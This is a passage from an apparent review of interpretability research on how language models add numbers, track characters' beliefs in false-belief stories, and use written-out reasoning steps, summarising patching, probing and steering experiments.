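To distinguish components that carry the numbers from those that carry the result, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching test with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 36 + 59 and 41 + 54 (both 95). Patching a component that carries the numbers should still disturb the model, but patching one that carries only the result should change little. The upper half of the MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2 per cent of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, but only 4.4 per cent when the answers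 matched. For attention, the same layers mattered most in both tests. They concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token and the MLPs there compute the result. Three other models gave similar results for the MLPs.

Block outputs alone would not reveal this division, because each one already combines what attention and the MLP added.

Stolfo and colleagues couldn't identify the heads that retrieve the numbers because they treated each attention sublayer as a whole, which they list as a limitation. Nikankin and colleagues later patched heads separately and found that only a few matter, each copying information from a single position to the last position.

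### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the middle and upper MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many responded to simple numerical patterns. For instance, one neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

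They call this a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron applies a narrow rule and the right answer gets the most support overall. An invented example for 36 + 59, with one point per rule, shows how this could work:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One number is odd and one even, so the result is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
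| The numbers are in the 30s and 50s, so the result is 80 to 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

No rule identifies 95 by itself, and the block output contains only their combined result.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types by comparing the prompts that activated them with the prompts that each rule covers. They could classify 91 per cent of the most important neurons this way. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

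The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Prompts it got wrong matched slightly more rule neurons than prompts it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer less support in total. However, the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, so a rule may only approximate what a neuron computes.

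### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the block outputs instead. They fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and found that the outputs of its first block change with the number in a partly periodic way, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 and a straight line, which gives a shape they call a generalised helix:

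```
helix(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 ]
```

C is a matrix that they fitted to the block outputs. Each period works like a clock face on which the number sets the angle of the hand. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The result is odd |
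| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

In principle, the clock with period 100 would nearly be enough, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn one into the other. On the clock with period 10, they are 36° apart. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which have the same angle on all four clocks.

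The fitted helix describes something the model uses. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the whole block output for one number into a run with a different number, the logit of the right answer rose by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in only the fitted helix, which uses nine values, raised it by 7.21. Patching in only the nine directions along which the outputs vary most raised it by 6.13.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J's components add 36 and 59. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for 95, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The inputs to the most important neurons were also periodic, and replacing them with fitted values kept about 75 per cent of the original accuracy.

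Kantamneni and Tegmark know which MLPs take in the helices for 36 and 59 and produce the helix for 95, but not how the MLPs do this. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. Tracing components explained more of the addition than the block outputs did, but not this crucial step.

### A rough total and a last digit

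Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the total, and the other works out its last digit. The last-digit path includes a "lookup table" feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes results ending in 5.

Suppose the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer, although neither does alone. If the estimate is accurate to within about five, the model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1. If the estimate is too low, this mechanism should produce 85, an error of ten.

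This result comes from an attribution graph built from transcoder features, with the attention patterns frozen. Freezing them leaves less unexplained here than it would for a multiple-choice question, because the prompt contains only two numbers and the model needs both.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts rest on measurements at different sites:

| Account | Sites measured | How the model gets 95 |
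|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Outputs of whole attention and MLP sublayers | Attention brings 36 and 59 to the last token, and upper MLPs compute the result |
| Narrow rules | Heads, MLPs and single neurons, with probes on block outputs | 95 satisfies more rules than any other number |
| Helix | Block outputs, heads, MLPs and the inputs to neurons | MLPs combine the angles for 36 and 59 |
| Two paths | Transcoder features standing in for MLPs | An estimate and a last digit together leave only 95 |

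Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the angle for period 10 will be most active for sums with a particular last digit, so someone sorting neurons by rule would say it follows a last-digit rule. A neuron that responds to the straight line would seem to follow a rule about the size of the result. Claude's two paths fit either description.

The accounts differ over whether the model builds a single representation of the sum before it chooses an answer. In the helix account it does, whereas in a bag of rules many neurons can independently support an answer such as 95. For GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared representation, because the helix for the sum fits the block outputs at the last token well and MLPs 14 to 18 affect the answer mainly through later components. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the same helix had less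 causal effect. The helix also did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division and multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four basic operations and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

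### Calendars, variables and longer sums

Newer work gives some support to a shared mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B using the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and times of day. The mechanism consists of several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for months and weekdays, where periods of 12 and 7 might be expected. The paper cautions against treating the mechanism as one self-contained adder, since the circles are several interacting parts.

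*Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that performs modular addition on either plain numbers or the values of variables. The model appears to use the same periodic mechanism in the second layer's MLP in both cases, but when the prompt contains variables, attention first has to find their values. An explanation of the MLP therefore covers the addition but not the choice of what to add, which depends on the query and key weights.

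In a longer sum, the model also has to handle carries. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, which it writes one digit at a time from the left. It must therefore choose each digit before it has written the digits to the right, although those may produce a carry. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each position, where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on:

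```
Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + ...
carry = Φ rounded down
```

In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8 and the carry potential Φ is (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 9. In 36 + 54, Φ is exactly 1.0, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry and give 80 instead of 90. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error, which would explain why its mistakes are concentrated where Φ is close to a whole number.

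Wen and colleagues' account comes mainly from the final block's output, where probes could read the column sum, the carry and often the right digit even when the model wrote a wrong one. Using these readings to check the model's answers corrected many errors. However, no later block uses that output, so finding the carry there doesn't show how the model calculated or used it. Wen and colleagues can use block outputs to predict when errors are likely, but they don't identify the heads that collect the columns or the MLPs that estimate the potential.

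### Several calculations in one forward pass

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied chains of additions and subtractions such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", in which the model has to give c without writing down a or d. All results were modulo 23, so that 23 counts as 0 and no number needs more than one token. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems with one to five steps, where each step is one addition or subtraction.

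When every training problem listed its steps in the order of calculation, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and almost 90 per cent of seven-step ones, although its training included neither length.

Lin and colleagues changed a number early in the problem and patched block outputs from the changed run into the original one. The patches had an effect at the end of each step in turn, in progressively higher layers. In a second test, they changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same. For example, "a=4+6, d=a+5" and "a=4+1, d=a+10" both give d = 15. Patching between such problems had an effect during the first two steps, but much less from the third step onwards. This is good evidence that later steps use the value of d rather than starting again from the original numbers.

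Each step took six tokens. When the researchers let every token attend only to itself and the five tokens before it, the model could no longer solve five-step problems at all. This alone isn't strong evidence for step-by-step calculation, because almost any method has to read earlier steps. Accuracy recovered rapidly once the window reached the previous step's result. This is more informative, because a model that gathered all the numbers at the end and only then calculated would presumably need a much wider window.

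Block outputs were enough to reveal the sequence of steps in this model. However, Lin and colleagues had to patch attention and MLP sublayers separately to find that attention in the middle layers passes intermediate results along, while MLPs matter most in layers near the bottom and top.

The method depended on a fixed order in the training data. A model trained on the same kind of problems with their steps shuffled solved only 37 to 43 per cent of five-step problems. Putting the steps of a test problem in the right order barely helped. Accuracy depended most on whether a variable was subtracted. With the steps in order, accuracy on five-step problems was 92 per cent when no variable was subtracted, 20 per cent when one was, and 3 to 5 per cent when more than one was.

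This points to a shortcut in which the model combines the numbers with their signs. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", it can get c as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the middle step is "b=3−a", the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted, so the shortcut fails. The model trained on ordered steps had only slightly more trouble with such problems, so a transformer of this size can learn to solve them. But even that model had an easier task than general reasoning, because the variable it needed always came from the previous step.

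Lin and colleagues saw a similar decline in large models from 2024 that had to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent when two variables were subtracted. It scored higher on nine-step problems in which no variables were subtracted. The researchers didn't examine these models' activations, so the shortcut is only a likely explanation. The Jacobian lens results on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 suggest that newer models calculate some intermediate results without writing them out, although that expression contained no variables to keep track of.

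### Whether reasoning sits in one matrix

These studies all look for the components that carry out a calculation. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2025), Shao and Wu instead looked for the weights that turn an ordinary model into one that reasons well. They propose that these are mainly the weights in the attention output projection (the matrix W_O).

DeepSeek trained several models further on written-out reasoning. This training changed the output projections more than any other kind of weight matrix in the models with 7 billion parameters or more, and second most in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

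Shao and Wu then moved individual parts of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model into the original. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the original scored 6.7 per cent and the trained model 23.3 per cent. Moving only the output projections raised the original's score to 20 per cent, while moving the MLPs, or the query, key and value matrices, reduced it to zero. With so few problems, the improvement amounts to four more correct answers. The same swap brought no notable gain in the 7-billion-parameter models. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalisation weights no longer matched, but moving those as well didn't help.

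For larger models they trained selected parts on 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, plus output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, plus queries, keys and values | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
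| Whole model | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, training only the output projections, about a tenth of the parameters, brought most of the benefit of training all of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it brought only a third of the benefit.

The experiment shows that training the output projections, together with the embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights, can be enough to improve the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that the output projections are special, because the researchers didn't train the MLPs, or only the queries, keys and values, in their place. A model could also already have most of the ability it needs in other weights, and training the output projections might change only how it uses them.

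Shao and Wu's further claim that other parts handle conversation has weaker support. They set one kind of matrix at a time to zero in blocks 5 to 30 and checked whether the model could still hold a sensible conversation. It could without the output projections, but not without the queries or the keys. But zeroing the output projections removes everything that attention adds in those blocks, including any effect of the queries and keys. The model apparently converses better with no attention output than with a wrong one, which doesn't show that the queries and keys are more important for conversation. Shao and Wu also call these observations weaker, and acknowledge that they used few model families and relied partly on judging individual outputs.

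The hypothesis is also consistent with the finding that MLPs compute sums, because an output projection can only pass on what the heads have collected, and later MLPs may do the calculation.

### From short sums to word problems and proofs

Most detailed accounts cover sums in which each number is one token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran its arithmetic experiments only on a Llama model because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers. A model that receives 36 as "3" and "6" has to either combine the digits first or work on them separately. Nikankin and colleagues say their conclusions might not hold for such models.

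Word problems also require the model to work out what to calculate. In the problem about Ana's boxes of pens, it has to connect the 12 with the boxes and select multiplication before it can do the arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues left such problems to future work, but tested a small part of the task with questions like "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The upper MLPs at the last token accounted for 8.7 per cent of the MLP effect on these questions, compared with 40.2 per cent for sums. Finding the right number in a text therefore seems to depend on different parts of the model than adding does. The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that a model may also check a sum it has been given without working it out.

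Most of the evidence on harder mathematics is about controlling models' performance. Hong and colleagues improved accuracy on school problems by shifting block outputs, and Shao and Wu improved it on competition problems by training selected weights, but neither team traced how a model solved a particular problem. None of these studies provides even this kind of evidence for proofs. A model usually writes out a proof over many forward passes, so a complete account of how it adds 36 and 59 would explain only a small part of how it produces a proof.

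## Reasoning about what other people believe

When a model is asked what someone believes, the text often contains two plausible answers, and the model has to pick the one that fits what the person knows. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions, and they often test it with false-belief tasks.

One such task comes from BigToM, a benchmark of short stories with two-option questions. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor doesn't see this, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In the true-belief version she sees the swap, so the right answer is almond milk. A model that always reports what is really in the pitcher gets only the true-belief version right.

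The question takes several steps because the answer depends on what Noor saw, but here too a model may get it right through a shortcut. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites work by Ullman in which models began to fail when he altered the stories in ways that wouldn't change a person's answer.

### Reading and steering beliefs

Early work on the internals relied on probes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token to predict whether the statement was true and whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's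 belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

To test whether the model uses this information, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the best probes:

```
steered output = head output + α × σ × θ
```

θ is the probe's direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. The table gives the percentage of belief questions answered correctly. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

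| Direction added | Mistral: true / false / both | DeepSeek 7B: true / false / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Character believes the statement | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Character believes it, but it is untrue | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

Shifting the heads' activations along the direction for the character's belief had little effect, although a probe could read that belief. The combined direction worked much better in Mistral. In DeepSeek, it improved accuracy on false-belief stories but reduced it on true-belief ones, and the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly barely changed. The steering may simply have made DeepSeek more likely to give the outdated answer, whatever the character had seen.

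*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* later trained the same kind of probe on each head of models that also process images and video. Such probes don't show how a model determines whether Noor saw the swap, or how it uses that to produce the answer "oat milk".

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, set out to explain those steps. They wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, in which they could change any one element without making the rest incoherent. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes is in the bottle or the cup. If the character has no way of knowing, the right answer is "unknown".

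They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has 80 blocks and answered 95 per cent of the basic questions correctly. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

According to their account, the model numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, whatever their names are. These labels, called ordering IDs, occupy a small part of the residual stream at the relevant tokens. The model then uses them in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback:

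1. The model copies a label to an earlier token, where it serves as an address. The same token holds some useful information, the payload.
2. It copies the same label to a later token, where it serves as a pointer.
3. A head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key made from the address. The head therefore attends to the earlier token.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the payload to the later token.

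For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model needs two lookbacks from the last token of the prompt to the token "coffee":

| Lookback | Pointer at the last token | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Second character, second container | Second character, second container | The label "second drink" |
| Answer | Second drink | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

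The model processes text from left to right, so it reaches "coffee" before the question appears. Prakash and colleagues suggest that labelling information for later use is therefore more practical than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

### An answer that is wrong for both stories

The most important experiment tests whether the last token holds a label before it holds a word. In the original run, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other run, Carla first fills her cup with tea, Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink, and the right answer is "tea".

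The researchers copied the block output at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. The result should depend on what that vector contains:

| Content of the copied vector | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The names in the question, "Carla" and "cup" | Coffee |
| The word "tea" | Tea |
| The label "first drink" | Beer |

The model consistently answered "beer" when the vector was copied at any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when it was copied after layer 56.

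"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, so the model can't have copied a finished answer from the other run. The word doesn't appear in the tea story, so the copied vector contained nothing about beer, and some head in a later layer must have retrieved the word from the original story. The copied label apparently determined where that head attended. Between layers 52 and 56, the model replaces the label with the word.

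This result alone doesn't establish which label the vector holds, since "first character" and "first container" would also lead to "beer". Prakash and colleagues used swaps at other tokens to work out the order of the steps. They found the labels for characters and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the copies at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. They conclude that the last token has the label for the right drink from about layer 34.

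In one of these swaps, the researchers exchanged the labels at the characters and containers but froze the vectors at the drinks. The pointer changed while the addresses stayed the same, and the model gave the other drink. Without the freeze, the pointer and the addresses changed together, so they still matched, and the answer mostly stayed the same. If the labels were only a by-product of reading the story, freezing the vectors at the drinks shouldn't make this difference.

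*Mixing Mechanisms* describes retrieval by position as the prevailing view and proposes two additional mechanisms. In one, the model uses the queried entity's name to find the group that contains it. In the other, it uses a pointer to the answer word, which fails if that word isn't in the text. A pointer to "tea" would have failed in the beer and coffee story, which doesn't mention tea, so the answer "beer" supports retrieval by position here. However, position may be unusually easy to use in stories with two items in a fixed order.

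### When one character can see the other

So far, Bob and Carla have been unaware of each other's actions. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about the observed character.

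They took stories in which the queried character couldn't see the other and patched in block outputs from versions in which the character could. If the patch works, the answer changes from "unknown" to the drink:

| Tokens patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From about 10 onwards |

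Between layers 24 and 31, the patches worked only when applied together. A lookback would explain this, because patching only one end leaves the pointer and the address mismatched. It is less clear what the model retrieves. Prakash and colleagues think it is the observed character's label, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

### Two readings of the same experiments

People who think block outputs are enough can cite the lookback study as a success for their view. The researchers found the steps by patching block outputs, without tracing any heads or neurons. They also predicted the surprising answer "beer" before the experiment confirmed it. The state argument implies that the labels were somewhere in the block outputs, and the researchers found which tokens and layers held them.

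The mechanism Prakash and colleagues found is a description of attention. A pointer works only because some head's query weights make it match an address at another token. The block outputs show that the last token holds "first drink" at layer 52 and "beer" at layer 56, but they don't show which heads make the change or how those heads compare the pointer with the address. Prakash and colleagues infer a QK circuit but don't isolate it.

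Their appendices contain two pieces of more direct evidence. The first is an attention knockout in stories with visibility statements. The researchers blocked all heads at the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connections one layer at a time. Accuracy fell whichever sentence they blocked, and it stayed low past layer 15 when they blocked both the previous visibility sentence and the one about the observed character's action. This shows that information from those sentences matters, but the knockout covers whole sentences and all heads at once, and it doesn't test the step from "second drink" to "coffee".

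The other evidence comes from the weights. For each head, the researchers measured how strongly its query weights read from the part of the residual stream that holds the drink's label, and its value weights from the part that holds the word. Heads in later layers scored highest on both, as the account predicts. But this evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't switch off or change any of these heads. They also didn't measure the key weights, which would have to read the address.

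A more direct test would repeat the tea and coffee experiment with the last token's attention patterns frozen at their original values. The heads would then keep reading from "coffee", so copying in the label "first drink" should no longer produce "beer". QK attribution could show which features make the right heads attend to the right drink.

### When belief and reality conflict

Steele and colleagues studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They tested open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

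Distributed alignment search on these prompts found two separate mechanisms. One, called a value slot, is a small subspace at the colour word that holds the colour. It was trained on questions about belief, but it worked 87 to 95 per cent as well on questions about reality. The slot therefore doesn't determine whether the model reports Anna's belief or the fact.

That choice depends on another subspace, called the router, at the end of the question. To test it, the researchers used a prompt ending in "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. They then copied in the router's part of the activation from a sentence about someone's belief that a different object had a third colour. If the copied part contained a colour, the model should have answered with that third one. It answered "blue", the believed colour in the original prompt, every time, so the copied part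 made the model report a belief without supplying the colour.

As in the "beer" result, the copied activation determined where the model retrieved its answer from. The router is also active in ordinary runs. Removing it from OLMo-2 7B, without copying anything in, cut accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that distributed alignment search found a route the model doesn't normally use.

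The experiments also show that information can be readable at a site without controlling the answer there. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word could tell perfectly whether the colour came from a belief or from reality, in every layer from 1 to 28. Yet the value slot at that word affected questions about both belief and reality, so examining only that word would reveal the distinction but not where the model uses it.

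Steele and colleagues think the router may closely resemble the pointer in the lookback account, but they say the QK circuit needs testing before the two are treated as the same. Their interventions, like most of those by Prakash and colleagues, change the residual stream, not the attention heads.

They also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. Changing which event the character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases, but almost never changed a stated belief. The two kinds of belief largely share a value slot. The lookback for visibility therefore seems to be one way of filling that slot, and the model doesn't need it when Anna's belief is stated in the text.

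### Heads and weights

A few studies have looked for particular components. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an automated research system to find attention heads in Pythia-1B. In their task, the model had to distinguish a fact from someone's conflicting belief, such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place and where James thinks it does.

Setting one head in layer 4 to zero cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, but accuracy on questions about the fact was still 71 per cent. Removing three other heads instead cut accuracy on questions about the fact from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on questions about the belief to 100 per cent. Neither ablation made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

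This shows that the model needs different heads for the two kinds of question, but not that these heads specialise in beliefs. Without the three heads, the model may just repeat the place named in the prompt, which is the right answer about James's belief but the wrong answer about the fact. If so, the heads could more generally promote what the model learned in training over information in the prompt. A prompt that gives the wrong place without attributing it to anyone would test this.

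In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used gradients to find individual weights that matter for false-belief tasks. They left out the weights that also matter for ordinary text and set those that remained to the average value of their matrix. Changing at most a few thousandths of one per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy from 62 to 49 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 67 to 43 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Random changes didn't have this effect.

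The largest changes were in the query and key weights. Wu and colleagues link them to rotary positional encoding and to attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to put most of their attention on the first token. Changing the weights moved some of this attention to other tokens. The models also became worse at repeating a text and answering general knowledge questions, so the weights aren't specific to theory of mind. A model that can't represent positions in a text correctly will also make errors about who saw what.

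The results are less consistent than the two averages suggest. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 38 per cent before and after the change, and its accuracy on one type of false-belief question rose from 19 to 55 per cent. For each model, the researchers reported the setting that lowered its theory-of-mind score the most. They found no harmful pattern in Jamba 1.5 Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding.

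### How much a short story can show

In the CausalToM stories about Bob and Carla, nobody holds a false belief. Each container gets one drink, and each character either knows which drink it is or has no belief about it. The prompt also tells the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. The model could use much the same lookbacks to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which doesn't require theory of mind. The binding and answer lookbacks are therefore better evidence about how models keep track of things in a text than about how they understand people.

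Prakash and colleagues also tested stories from BigToM in which a character's belief is actually false, including stories like Noor's. In Llama 3 70B, patching had effects at layers similar to those in CausalToM. Patching the drink's label at the last token had an effect in layers 33 to 51, and patching the word itself had an effect after layer 59. But they couldn't repeat every experiment, and they call the evidence preliminary. The labels also occupied quite different subspaces from those in CausalToM. The model may therefore follow the same sequence of steps in new stories, even though a direction found in one set of stories doesn't carry over to another.

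With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer the basic questions, and Qwen2.5 14B still used the same two lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the three-character version with statements about who could see whom, so the researchers couldn't test the visibility lookback on it.

Predicting what someone will do takes more steps than identifying what they believe, because it also depends on what they want. In the BigToM results listed by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 identified a character's false belief in 98 per cent of stories but predicted the resulting action in only 81 per cent. When it had to infer a false belief from an action, it scored 53 per cent, close to chance for two options. GPT-4 is an old model, but these questions require steps that the lookback experiments don't cover. Steele and colleagues likewise say that their prompts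 test who believes what, but not how people act on their beliefs.

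## Reasoning written out step by step

Most of the experiments so far concern answers that a model gives in one forward pass. Models trained for reasoning usually write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, each in its own pass. A new pass starts from the token the model has just written. It can use the results of earlier passes only through the written tokens and through attention to the keys and values that the model stores for every earlier position in every block.

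Writing a result down makes it available to a model's lower blocks. Suppose a model with 32 blocks works out a number in block 20. At later positions, blocks 21 to 32 can read that number through attention, but blocks 1 to 20 can't, because the keys and values they use come from lower blocks. Once the model writes the number as a token, that token becomes input to the next pass, and every block can use it. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer with a fixed number of blocks can't solve inherently serial problems in a single pass. In these problems, the amount of step-by-step work grows with the input.

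### A calculation in three steps

Suppose Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 8 pens and divides the rest equally among 4 jars. The model writes "3 × 12 is 36, minus 8 is 28, divided by 4 is 7". If each number is one token, three passes do the arithmetic:

| Number written | Calculation | Inputs given in the question | Input found only in the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 × 12 | 3 and 12 | None |
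| 28 | 36 − 8 | 8 | 36 |
| 7 | 28 ÷ 4 | 4 | 28 |

The model produces the 7 at the last "is", so the block outputs at that position must contain the 7 by the final layer. Lower layers probably contain the 28 and the 4. None of these outputs has to contain the 36 or the 12, because the division doesn't use them. With a perfect record of that one position, we could explain the division but not where the 28 came from.

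The state argument for block outputs still holds for each pass. But models often draw each token at random from the output probabilities, so the internals of one pass don't determine the text that follows.

The written steps don't prove that the model relied on them. It might have worked out the answer, 7, while reading the question. To test this, an experimenter could change the written 28 to 24 and let the model continue. A model that divides the written number by 4 should write 6, while one that already has an answer might still write 7.

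### Heads that fetch the next input

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied written steps in transformers with two blocks and one head per block. In one task, the model received a list of 0s and 1s and had to write, entry by entry, whether the number of 1s so far was odd (1) or even (0). For the list 1, 1, 0, 1 it should write 1, 0, 0, 1. It can produce the third of these as follows:

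1. The first block's head attends to the marker that ends the input and copies the marker's position.
2. The first MLP compares that position with the current one, which shows that the third entry is next.
3. The second block's head attends to the third entry, a 0.
4. The second MLP combines this 0 with the token the model has just written, also a 0, and the result is 0.

Cabannes and colleagues worked out this mechanism in theory, named it an iteration head, and found matching attention patterns in the trained models. The patterns hardly changed with the contents of the list, because the heads select inputs by position. After the researchers retrained only the second MLP of a model trained to copy lists, the model solved the odd-or-even task perfectly. The attention heads could therefore fetch inputs for either task, while the MLP carried out the step.

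In the iteration-head circuit, the previous result is already at the current position and the second head fetches the next input, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's earlier output. In longer reasoning, a model also has to find results it wrote many sentences ago.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied a larger model, Llama 2 7B. They used invented categories so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. Given "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", the model had to decide whether Max is bright, and wrote out each inference before answering. They divided this text into ten subtasks, which involved choosing what to write next, copying a statement or inferring a new one.

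The three kinds of subtask largely used the same heads, not the separate circuits the researchers had expected. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90 per cent of its accuracy. The heads that wrote the answer to a subtask were all in block 16 or later.

Dutta and colleagues then traced where these heads got their information. It came through several parallel routes from the question, the model's own reasoning, and the worked examples at the start of the prompt. For new inferences, such as "Max is a tumpus", some heads took the answer from the text the model had just written, while for copied statements they mainly used the question.

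This is evidence that the written reasoning isn't the model's only source. However, the researchers traced the routes by looking at attention and applying the unembedding matrix to each head's output. They didn't block the routes one by one, so the traces don't show how much each contributed.

### From the reasoning to the answer

Newer models often write a long stretch of reasoning before a separate, short final answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, in this case by training smaller models on reasoning written by its large model R1. On MATH-500, skipping the reasoning lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

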